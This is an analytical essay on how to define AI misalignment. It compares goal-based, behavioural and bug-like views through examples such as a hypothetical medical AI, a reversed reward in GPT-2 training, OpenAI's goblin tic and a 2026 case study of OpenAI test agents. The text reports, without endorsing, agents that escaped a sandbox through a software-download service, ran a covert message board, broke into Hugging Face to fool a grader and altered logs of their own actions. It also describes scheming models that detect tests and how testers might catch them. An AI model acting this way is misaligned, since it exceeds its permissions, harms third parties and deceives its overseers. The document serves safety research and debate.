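Researchers have contributed to the confusion between misalignment and malice through their choice of words. Yudkowsky called the danger "Unfriendly AI", Bostrom described a system that turns "treacherous" and then "strikes", and Google DeepMind's diagram describes a misaligned AI as an adversary. To specialists, these words can describe a system whose actions conflict with what people want, whatever the cause. Other readers will naturally take them to mean malice. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used calmer language, classing loss of control as a risk from malfunctions, alongside bias and poor reliability, and covering malicious use separately.

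### Saints, sycophants and schemers

Ajeya Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021) explains the problem with a hiring analogy that doesn't depend on hostility either. An eight-year-old has inherited a company and a vast fortune, and has to choose an adult to manage everything. The child can't see CVs or ask for references, and has to rely on an interview or work trial they design themselves. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on the blog Cold Takes, summarises the possible applicants as "saints", who genuinely want to help, "sycophants", who want to make the child happy in the short run even if it does harm later, and "schemers", who want the wealth and power for themselves. All of them might do equally well in the trial, just as AI models with different aims might produce the same outputs in training.

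A saint has no hidden aim. A sycophant wants the child's approval and will often do good work to get it, but may hide a loss that would upset the child. A schemer wants approval only as a means, and misleads the child across many situations to further an aim the child doesn't share. Even a schemer needn't dislike the child, just as an embezzler can be fond of the person he steals from.

These types are harder to apply to real models because they describe motives. The April 2025 version of ChatGPT behaved like a sycophant, but its answers alone don't show whether it was pursuing approval or had just learned a flattering way of writing. Similarly, a coding agent that wrongly reports that it has finished all its tasks may be seeking the developer's approval, or it may have failed to check its work.

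The CoinRun agent doesn't fit any of the types, since it pursued the wrong goal openly. A comparable applicant might be an honest accountant who keeps all the company's cash in the vault because that happened to be right during the trial. The paperclip maker could also begin this way. It would become a schemer once it understood that people might switch it off and that it could prevent this by pleasing them.

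### Failures left without a name

If misalignment requires a wrong goal, most observed failures either don't qualify or can't be shown to qualify. The coding agents in Tang and colleagues' study mostly wasted developers' time, which is no evidence of a wrong goal. Researchers still disagree about whether today's models have consistent goals. Ngo and colleagues take no firm position on how far existing networks have goals in their sense, and argue only that having such goals will become much more common. Someone using this definition might tell the developer whose agent destroyed a store of user accounts that this wasn't misalignment, because nobody had found a wrong goal behind it.

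Defenders of this view can reply that these failures already have names, such as bug, mistake and capability failure. Carlsmith also keeps a broad term, "unintended behaviour", which includes misaligned behaviour, so the developer can still report these failures under that term. He chose "unintended" over "unwanted" because "unwanted" would cover too much. For example, he might want AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, to help him find love, but its failure to do so isn't a fault.

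They can also argue that the failures people notice are a poor guide to the ones that matter most. The forum post *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* takes this position. It gives a quite positive view of current models' alignment but expresses serious worry about future models. The post argues that alignment would be relatively easy if it only meant training away behaviour that people can easily detect. But it counts reward hacking among these easily detected *alignment* problems, so it supports treating them as less serious while still calling them misalignment.

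The reply is weakest for agents that cheat. An agent that edits a test so that its faulty program appears to pass has done more than make a mistake, but one incident doesn't show that it has a goal it would pursue elsewhere. "Unintended behaviour" is accurate but leaves out what makes the case worrying. METR's terms, "overreach" and "deception", are more informative because they describe what the agent did, and we can use them without knowing its goal.

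This view leaves out other failures that could make people lose control of things they care about. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, disruption by AI can make people lose control even if no AI system gains any. In the traffic jam example, the stranded drivers lost control of their journeys because the navigation app didn't account for the combined effect of its diversions. A regulator who looked only for systems with wrong goals would miss this failure.

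Carlsmith would probably answer that such failures are easier to contain. He points out that the damage from a bridge collapse stays limited, whereas an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory becomes harder to stop as it spreads. He expects a capable system that seeks power to be more like the virus. This argument doesn't depend on keeping the word "misalignment" for such systems. If the distinction proves too hard to draw, Carlsmith suggests, people could stop talking about alignment and discuss unintended behaviour, or catastrophic behaviour "whatever its source".

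## Misalignment as a kind of bug

Bostrom's paperclip maker gets its goal from a programming mistake, so the same failure can involve both a bug and a wrong goal. Some engineers who test complicated machines go further and argue that most of the misalignment seen so far is bug-like.

Yoav Hollander makes this case in Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?*, published in July 2026. Foretellix sells tools for testing self-driving vehicles. Hollander helped invent coverage-driven verification, a way of testing systems that became standard for computer chips, and led the creation of three industry standards, according to the note at the end of Hollander (2025). He has decades of relevant experience, but also a professional interest in concluding that alignment needs more verification. He is fairly confident about how bugs relate to misalignment but much less confident that his field's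 tools can help with strategic deception.

Hollander calls an AI system aligned if it reliably does what the people it works for intend, across the situations where they use it. It has to pursue the objective they had in mind, not just the metric they gave it, and respect their constraints. In his view, bugs and misalignment only partly overlap, because some bugs are only capability failures and strategic deception is misalignment that doesn't behave like a bug.

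### Six failures of a medical AI

Hollander's example is a future system, Med-AI, that diagnoses patients, proposes and tracks treatment, and calls in a human doctor when necessary. He describes six ways it could go wrong, roughly in order of how much the system knows and hides.

The simplest case is a misspecified reward. Med-AI marks borderline symptoms as "resolved" because this raises its reward. Nobody specified that this was wrong, and Med-AI does not conceal it. Hollander counts this as both misalignment and a plain specification bug, which the designers can fix by adding a requirement.

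The next example is goal misgeneralisation. Med-AI is careful when a doctor is watching and cuts corners when no doctor is there. The reward was correct, but the training cases with a doctor present were also the more severe ones, so Med-AI learned to be careful when a doctor is present, although its designers wanted it to be careful when a case is severe. Coverage-driven verification is well suited to finding this fault. Testers list the ways in which situations vary, here severity and the presence of a doctor, and track which combinations they have tried. Severe cases without a doctor were rare in training, and in those cases the two rules lead to different behaviour. Testing that combination exposes the fault, and training on it teaches Med-AI not to treat a doctor's presence as a sign of severity.

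In the third case, motivated reasoning, Med-AI prescribes an overly expensive treatment because its reward favors expensive ones. Its written justification is clinically reasonable and sincere, like that of a doctor who has come to believe that the lucrative treatment is the right one. Hollander isn't sure there is always a fact of the matter about what such a system "knew".

In the fourth, Med-AI knows that cutting corners falls below the standard of care and that its standing rules forbid it, but it cuts them anyway because the reward is high enough. It doesn't hide this, so testers can measure it. In the fifth, it hides its shortcuts, but only where it expects somebody to check. Testers can often still catch it by trying many unusual situations it had no reason to prepare for. This stops working if Med-AI behaves well whenever it thinks it is being tested.

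The last case is strategic deception. Med-AI has an unintended objective that lasts across many episodes. It can distinguish training, testing and real use, and it adapts to how it is measured, for instance by managing the evidence testers see or corrupting their tools.

Only strategic deception falls outside the overlap between bugs and misalignment. Hollander calls the other five bug-like because testers can find them and engineers can repair them, often by improving the specification. His criterion is about repair and leaves open how the failure began, and strategic deception might also start with a badly chosen reward. The criterion also groups cases that need different repairs. When Med-AI knowingly breaks its rules, it has an implementation bug, and adding another rule is unlikely to help because the specification already forbade what it did.

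Hollander tentatively applied his scheme to the system card for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. He found no clear example of the two simplest cases, perhaps because companies remove such faults before publishing, but the intermediate cases were prominent. In a simulated business, the model refused in writing to join a price-fixing scheme while privately planning to match the cartel's prices. A coding agent found a finished solution in a project's history, recognised that the task was graded, used the solution and didn't tell the user. Anthropic's automated monitoring of the model's past activity found no long-term strategic deception. These examples fit his claim that most failures observed today are bug-like. But one company's account of its own models can't show how common each type is, and monitoring is least likely to find the type he places outside the overlap.

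He thinks specification bugs do the most damage. In his experience, they kill projects and people far more often than implementation bugs do. In one case, a delivery robot that was standing still blocked a wheelchair user from getting off a street crossing. Nobody had written that a stationary robot can be unsafe, because nobody had thought of it. Such gaps are obvious once found, but nobody can list them all in advance.

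### Bugs without misalignment

Suppose Med-AI fails to diagnose a rare disease that never appeared in its training. Hollander calls this an implementation bug and a capability failure, but not misalignment. But his definition of alignment requires a system to *reliably* do what its doctors intend, and Med-AI doesn't. He can exclude the case only by relying on the part of the definition about pursuing the intended objective, since Med-AI was presumably trying to diagnose the patient and couldn't. Anyone who takes the engineering view therefore still needs a way to find out what a system is pursuing.

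The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report for policymakers from the safety organisation Apollo Research, makes a similar exclusion. It divides malfunctions into misalignment and "pure malfunction". In misalignment, a system's goals, and therefore its actions, deviate from what people intended. In a pure malfunction, a system that isn't misaligned stops working as intended because of a problem such as a software failure.

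One example comes from GPT-3 and its predecessor, GPT-2. A language model reads text in chunks called tokens and stores a set of numbers for each one, which training adjusts when the token appears in the text. A few tokens, now called "glitch tokens", were in the vocabulary but almost never in the training text, so their numbers stayed more or less arbitrary. When users asked what one of them, "SolidGoldMagikarp", referred to, the model explained the word "distribute". The answer was bizarre, but nothing suggests that the model was pursuing an unusual goal when it gave it.

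Stix and colleagues argue that pure malfunctions would remain even if somebody solved the alignment problem. A malfunction in a highly capable system with broad access to critical infrastructure could still cause people to lose control. Ruling this out in advance would be extremely hard, because people often learn of a malfunction only when it occurs. This is a good practical reason to have separate words for misalignment and malfunction. The glitch token is a mild example, though, since a confused answer about one word is much less serious than a power grid disaster.

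The playbook treats all misalignment, including strategic deception, as malfunction, whereas Hollander doesn't think strategic deception is like a bug. Both can be right because they use different tests. Stix and colleagues ask whether a system works as people intended, and a deceptive system doesn't. Hollander asks whether the usual methods of finding and fixing bugs would work on it. The playbook also lists misspecified goals as a possible cause of misalignment, so a specification bug can cause a failure that the playbook doesn't class as a pure malfunction.

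### Whether software can malfunction at all

The philosophers Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) argue in *On malfunctioning software* that, strictly speaking, software can't malfunction. They start with physical objects, which can malfunction in two ways. An object *dysfunctions* when it does its job less reliably or less well than people can justifiably expect of its type, as a cracked windscreen wiper does. It *misfunctions* when it can do its job but has an avoidable bad side effect, like a film camera that takes good pictures but overheats.

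A cracked wiper is worse than other wipers of the same model, but one copy of a program isn't worse than another unless the hardware fails. Suppose a programmer means to multiply *x* by *y* but writes `x + y` by accident. Every copy of the program then adds the numbers, as written. The philosophers hold that the copies work correctly and the designer made the error. They allow that software can misfunction in one loose sense, when it is compared with similar software. For example, a word processor misfunctions in this sense if it restarts whenever the user switches to a right-to-left language and a comparable one doesn't. But they trace this to a design error too.

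By the same reasoning, the flattering version of ChatGPT would have worked perfectly as the system OpenAI actually built, and the only mistake would have been OpenAI's. Stuart Russell had already rejected this kind of excuse.

de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, reply that the argument rests on two assumptions that don't fit modern practice. One is that engineers have complete control over a machine's behaviour through the software they write. In fact, software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably. The other is that software is a self-contained unit, when creating and running it now involves the activities of many people and intermediaries. A program's performance can therefore vary, often for the worse, without a hardware failure or a design error. They are discussing software in general, but their point about control seems even stronger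 for a trained model. Its developers choose the data and the rewards, and nobody chooses the individual weights.

The argument that software can't malfunction is also mainly about where the error lies. Even if the designers are entirely to blame, someone still has to describe what the system now tends to do and decide how to respond.

### A reversed reward

In 2019, a slip in OpenAI's code trained a language model towards the worst output it could produce. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an attempt to make GPT-2 continue passages of text in a positive tone. People compared four possible continuations at a time and picked the best. A second model learned to predict their choices and turned them into a score, which served as the reward. A penalty kept GPT-2 from drifting too far from the original model, so that its writing stayed natural. In simplified form,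 training was supposed to maximise

score − β × drift

where β is a number that sets the strength of the penalty.

While reorganising the code, somebody introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Normally this would have produced incoherent text. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the combined result was a model that sought low scores while still writing natural English. In effect, training maximised

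−score − β × drift

The researchers had told the human raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. By following their instructions correctly, the raters were teaching the model to write it. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested that a device like Toyota's Andon cord, which workers can pull to halt a production line, would have let any rater stop the training.

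The sign error in OpenAI's training code was as ordinary a mistake as the online shop's `>` in place of `>=`. Once the shop's programmer corrects that character, the program charges the right amount on the next order. But correcting the training code would not have changed the model it had already produced. That model would still have generated explicit text, because its weights would have been the same. To get a usable model, the researchers had to train again from an earlier version.

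The GPT-2 case also has features of both misalignment and an accident. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) describes how people often sort AI disasters into misuse, misalignment and accidents. In misalignment the AI wanted the bad outcome, and in an accident the outcome came about through error. Grace finds these categories less helpful when she thinks about specific scenarios. An error caused GPT-2's explicit text, but the resulting model produced it consistently and fluently. "Wanted" is a strong word for GPT-2, but "accident" describes only how the model came to behave this way.

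### The goblin habit

A less obvious defect caused later OpenAI models to keep mentioning goblins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

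The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a clue in the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. One option, "Nerdy", told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The investigators then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher.

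This didn't explain why goblins also appeared for users who had never chosen Nerdy. OpenAI had applied the reward only with the Nerdy instructions, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The company attributes this to a feedback loop. Training rewarded a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mentioned creatures. The model then mentioned creatures more often, and developers used some of its outputs as examples for further training, which strengthened the habit. The examples used to train GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. The investigators also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

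OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never launched with the Nerdy personality, it still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding product, to suppress mentions of goblins.

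OpenAI contrasts the goblins with "model bugs" that show up in a collapsing test score or a jump in a training metric and "point back to a specific change". The goblins appeared gradually, and a single one in an answer could be charming. By the broader definition of a bug, though, the reward was defective, because it was meant to encourage playfulness but favoured particular words. This is a specification bug, although finding it took months and a comparison of many outputs.

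### Cause and disposition

These two cases suggest a way to reconcile the terms. "Bug" could name the defect that causes a failure, and "misalignment" the disposition it leaves in the system. One failure can then involve both, and the misalignment can remain after the bug is fixed, just as a doctor who learned a dangerous habit from a misprint in a medical textbook still needs retraining after the publisher corrects it.

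| Failure | Defect | Resulting disposition | Effect of correcting only the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's program overcharges | A wrong character in the code | Adds £4 to orders of exactly £50 | The overcharging stops |
| GPT-2 writes explicit text | A wrong sign in the training code | Writes explicit text after any opening | None on the trained model |
| GPT-5.5 mentions goblins | A reward that favours creature words | Brings creatures into unrelated answers | None on the trained model |
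| Med-AI misses a rare disease | Missing examples in training | Fails to recognise that disease | None on the trained model |

The distinction lets an investigator report the reversed sign and the resulting model as separate problems that need separate repairs. It also explains why finding a bug doesn't refute a charge of misalignment. If a company traces an agent's deception to a faulty reward, the agent may still be just as deceptive as before.

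But the distinction can't define misalignment on its own, as the last row of the table shows. Med-AI's failure to recognise the disease also remains after the training data is corrected, and Hollander is surely right that it isn't misalignment. Med-AI is unable to recognise the disease, whereas the faulty GPT-2 could presumably still have written a cheerful continuation but had been trained to write something else. A definition therefore has to specify which dispositions count, and the other views disagree about that. The goblin habit is misalignment in the behavioural sense because OpenAI didn't want it. It is misalignment in the goal-based sense only if the model pursued mentioning goblins as a goal, for example by steering conversations towards them, and OpenAI's account describes nothing like that.

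An engineer could also object that the weights are part of the system, so bad weights are themselves a fault, caused by an earlier fault in training. Avižienis and colleagues define a fault as the cause of an error, which allows this reading. So people could adopt the convention of using "bug" for the cause and "misalignment" for the disposition, but the words don't already have those meanings in everyday use. The convention would also change Hollander's picture, because strategic deception could be caused by a bug even if the usual methods of testing for bugs can't find it.

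### Systems that adapt to the test

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are more confident that ordinary engineering can handle misalignment. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say that a misaligned AI acts against the intent of its developer or user. They distinguish this from an accident because the system works as designed or commanded, but the design or command failed to express what the person meant. This describes a specification bug, but it doesn't cover the CoinRun agent, which learned the wrong goal even though its designers gave it the right reward.

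Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, people would shut it down and redesign it long before letting it run a factory. They call deception, in which a system only pretends to be aligned, "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception. If they missed something, protections outside the system, such as better cybersecurity and hardened infrastructure, would limit the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, by which they mean that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle the question.

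This is persuasive when people can see the misbehaviour, as when a robot steals paperclips in front of them, but less so when nobody is looking for it. Foretellix's *V&V takes on “Pacing the frontier”* (2026), Hollander's August follow-up, recounts that OpenAI's agents had been running a covert message board inside an internal software repository since early May. OpenAI wiped the board in July without knowing it existed, and the agents rebuilt it within days by another method. Hollander argues that the board went undetected because there was no check that would have found it. Developers can make a lenient test stricter, but when a test is missing they get no sign that anything is wrong. He says that mature verification teams spend much of their effort estimating what their checks don't cover, and that alignment researchers mostly don't.

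A harder problem arises if the system can recognise a test. Commenting on the LessWrong copy of *When is misalignment just a bug?*, a reader agreed that Hollander's methods would catch specification bugs but doubted that they would help against an adversarial system. Testers can vary severity, the presence of a doctor and many other things. But the reader argued that the only difference that matters to a sufficiently capable deceiver is whether it is being tested, and testers can't vary that within a test.

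Hollander conceded that testing a finished system's behaviour is not enough against a fully formed adversary, and that developers also need control measures, such as monitoring and containment, to limit what the system can do. He pointed out that developers can stress-test those measures without fooling the system about whether it is being tested. But he disputed that being tested is a single yes-or-no condition, because a system has to infer it from many cues. Testers can measure how easily the system tells artificial situations from real ones, then reduce the difference. He cited an Anthropic study in which changing single cues greatly altered models' behaviour.

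Hollander's more interesting reply is that training probably can't easily produce strategic deception all at once. A system would have to keep track of when people are watching, behave differently when they aren't, and suppress anything that would reveal this, so half-formed versions should leave evidence. Developers save copies of a model during training. They could test these copies on pairs of scenarios that differ only in signs of oversight, and look for the point where a gap in behaviour appears and begins to grow.

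Hollander acknowledges that the method works only if deception develops gradually through training. A capable model might instead work out in a single episode that it would benefit from deceiving people. The method also requires that early versions can't recognise the paired scenarios as a test, which may be hard to ensure with current models. Hollander notes that Anthropic found stronger internal signs of test awareness in Fable 5 during coding exercises in training than in normal use, although he had seen no evidence that the model behaved differently as a result.

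Fixing simpler faults should still help. When testers of a self-driving car stop finding new bugs, either the remaining risk is acceptable or their methods can't find the bugs that remain. With a very capable AI system, the system may also be adapting to the tests. Ordinary bugs can look like adaptation, because testers find the obvious ones first and the rest turn up in increasingly obscure situations. Fixing the ordinary bugs doesn't show which explanation is true, but it leaves fewer ordinary explanations for any strange behaviour that remains.

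In the August post, Hollander compares work on a mostly aligned model to safety engineering. He compares defence against an already misaligned model to security, which he considers extremely hard. His methods are meant for the safety problem. He proposes that developers return to a saved version they know to be good, try an improved form of training, test it under heavy pressure and repeat until the results are good enough. If they find a problem late, they may have to redo expensive training. The procedure depends on choosing a version that really was good, which developers can judge only from their earlier tests.

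Repeated testing and repair could encourage the adaptation that Hollander wants to detect. Charles Ofria's simulated organisms evolved to pass his test because he kept deleting the ones that failed it. Hollander is considering an experiment that would use this effect on purpose. Researchers would train a model in an environment with a deliberate gap in oversight and, over several rounds, close off the easy ways to cheat, so that the remaining cheating depended more on whether anyone was watching. They would then check whether scanning saved copies of the model revealed the change. He warns that the model might learn only to recognise the experiment's artificial signs of oversight, in which case the results would be weak evidence about real concealment.

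## A disputed case: the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI models

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The five views of misalignment lead to different conclusions about the break-in. OpenAI first called it a security incident and five weeks later described the agents' behaviour as misaligned. Some security experts said the models had only done what OpenAI asked, and an international incident monitor recorded it as a malfunction.

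### What happened

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known security flaw and has to use that flaw to take control of the program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated environments without direct internet access, and installed software through an internal service called Artifactory.

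From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some began exchanging messages through Artifactory, as earlier agents had done since May. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board by 13 July and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

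The agents reached the internet by exploiting a flaw in Artifactory that its makers didn't know about. They got into Hugging Face's production systems by using flaws in its software and users' credentials they had found exposed online. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, they ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never intended to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

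The agents had little to gain from attacking Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the message board, they knew how to produce correct flags without attacking the assigned programs. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed a grader would check whether they had used the assigned flaw. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how the grader worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

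### How the label changed

OpenAI's first public statement, on 21 July, had "security incident" in its title. In it, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". The statement mentioned a need to strengthen the models' alignment but did not call their behaviour misaligned.

On 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". It named four contributing patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. The technical report adds that the agents "were not trying to do the task as OpenAI had intended". This description is close to Christiano's definition of misalignment.

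Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, and Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, said that the model had done what it was asked. Mogull (2026) took a similar view in *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked*, published on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. He wrote that the AI had acted "to achieve its defined objective" and had not turned on people.

*OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026), an article in Fortune, quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who said the model found an unexpected way to pursue the goal it had been set but "didn't deviate from that fundamental goal". Nolan still classes the behaviour as misalignment, which she defines as behaviour the user did not intend. The two views don't really contradict each other, since Ó hÉigeartaigh was talking about the model's goal and Nolan about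 its behaviour.

The word "malfunction" comes from the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The monitor's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* attributes the attack to a malfunction during testing and a failure of control and containment. This is weak evidence of the OECD's view, because an AI system wrote the explanation and, according to the page, it doesn't represent the organisation's official views. The label is compatible with OpenAI's later label, since Stix and colleagues count misalignment as a kind of malfunction.

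ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called the event "the first autonomous agent cyber attack". The company's analysis, which the security firm ZeroPath quotes, concluded that from the agent's point of view the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat.

### Whether the models did what OpenAI asked

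The tasks' wording is strong evidence against Stamos and Woodward. *ExploitGym* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, counts an attempt as a success only if the agent exploits the flaw named in the task. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* quotes part of the benchmark's own prompt, which warns that success through "an unrelated vulnerability or technique does not satisfy this requirement". When that post appeared, OpenAI had not said whether it had changed the prompt for its own tests. Wijk and colleagues later reported that OpenAI's instructions also limited each agent to the specified flaw and said other approaches would fail.

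A defender of the models could reply that this wording defines success and doesn't forbid anything. OpenAI had asked the models to hack and had reduced their usual tendency to refuse such requests. But permission to attack one program didn't extend to attacking another company, and at least one agent read its instructions that way, writing, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

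The defence has a better argument in the grader, which checked only the flag. OpenAI's scoring was therefore looser than its instructions, and if the scoring was the real specification, an agent that submitted a flag obtained by cheating would have met it. But the agents didn't know that the grader checked only the flag. They thought it would enforce the written rule, and they tried to deceive it.

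It is fairer to say that the models pursued the result OpenAI asked for by a method it had ruled out. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported evidence that an agent kept pursuing its assigned objective after leaving the sandbox.

Many of the tasks were also defective. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, because some flaws can crash a program but can't give anyone control of it. OpenAI also found that agents became more likely to use the message board the longer they worked.

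This is good evidence that broken tasks helped cause the attack, and a task that nobody can complete as written is a bug in the test. But the bug only explains why an agent couldn't find the intended solution, and the agent could still have reported that it was stuck.

OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that such cheating increased over training runs that contributed to the research model. It now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and either stopping or asking what to do.

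### What the agents knew

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote that exploiting external infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no case where an agent concluded that the attack was a legitimate part of its task. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack quickly joined in.

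A few agents declined to take part. One called the attack "clearly unethical" after reading about it on the board. In another case, an agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the others for consent and dropped the idea when one of them vetoed it as social engineering. But such doubts rarely changed what agents did. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none that tried.

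One agent's behaviour is harder to classify. It wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and that its task did not cover Hugging Face, so it paused. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent took the message as authorisation and resumed. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate with other agents in some settings, so this agent may have been mistaken about who could give it permission. That mistake would only partly excuse it, because it had just correctly described the limits of its task.

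The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contain altered records. All the alterations that Wijk and colleagues noticed were small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive, but Wijk and colleagues found the alterations in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. According to both reports, the target of the deception was nearly always the automated grader. Evidence that the agents hid their actions from people was rare and mostly weak, although agents did write harmless-sounding descriptions for malicious changes to Hugging Face's files.

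Ó hÉigeartaigh said in July that the incident showed no sign of scheming or of trying to mislead users. Later evidence makes the claim about scheming harder to defend, because hundreds of agents cooperated for days on plans to deceive a grader. It still doesn't show that they were hiding an aim from OpenAI's staff.

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices and far more text than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They caught it making errors, found that it often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had lied. The check on whether agents understood that their behaviour was unintended covered only 10 to 30 transcripts.

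OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered, supplied the data and could redact non-public information. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. They studied only agents that had found the message board, so the 90% figure does not cover the tens of thousands of other agents, most of which never used the board.

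### Software flaws, containment and conduct

The flaws in Artifactory and in Hugging Face's software were ordinary bugs, and they explain how the agents got out of one system and into another. Fixing them in advance would have blocked the route the agents took, but it would not necessarily have stopped them from trying. On 8 May, an agent was working on a spreadsheet task that it couldn't complete because the necessary files were online. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed. The attempt did no harm, but the agent was already doing something OpenAI had tried to prevent.

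Weak containment helps to explain why the attack went so far. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calling sandboxes "notoriously insecure". She points out that this sandbox was never truly sealed, because the models could connect to a service for downloading software.

OpenAI also missed early warnings. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, an alert led staff to agents using Artifactory as a message board, but the staff on call said there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but wasn't running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

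OpenAI had removed other safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, including the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products and the standing instructions that encourage models to stay within bounds. In later experiments, it found that ChatGPT's normal setup and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to attack outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

That result is reassuring for customers, but it leaves the cause uncertain. The instructions may have supplied missing information about what OpenAI wanted, as seems to have happened when Google DeepMind clarified the shutdown task for Gemini. Or they may have suppressed a tendency that the model still has. The agents' own remarks about scope are evidence against the idea that they simply lacked information.

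Bugs and poor containment also can't explain why agents behaved differently from one another. An agent that refused to join the attack had read the same board and worked under the same reduced safeguards as agents that joined. The models' conduct therefore explains part of the event. *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, concludes that better infrastructure and safeguards won't be enough and that developers need to fix how they train models. It adds that nobody yet knows how to do that.

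### Five verdicts

| View of misalignment | Verdict | Main reason | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any departure from what people intended | Misaligned | OpenAI wanted the agents to stay in the sandbox and use the assigned flaw | Proof that OpenAI had authorised the attack |
| Not trying to do what the operator wants | Probably misaligned | The agents were trying to make it look as if they had done the task properly | Evidence that they sincerely thought OpenAI wanted a pass by any means |
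| Knowingly going against intent | Misaligned, at least for agents that recognised the limits of their task | They wrote that the attack was out of scope and continued | Evidence that they took Hugging Face's servers for part of the test |
| Pursuing the wrong goal | Plausible but unproved | They sought a passing grade for days, by many different methods | Tests of the same model on unrelated tasks |
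| A kind of bug | Both a bug and misalignment | Faulty tasks and rewards contributed, and monitoring can detect the behaviour | Evidence that the agents behaved well whenever they expected people to check |

The verdict based on behaviour alone is the most certain but the least informative, because it would be the same if a bug had sent the agents to Hugging Face.

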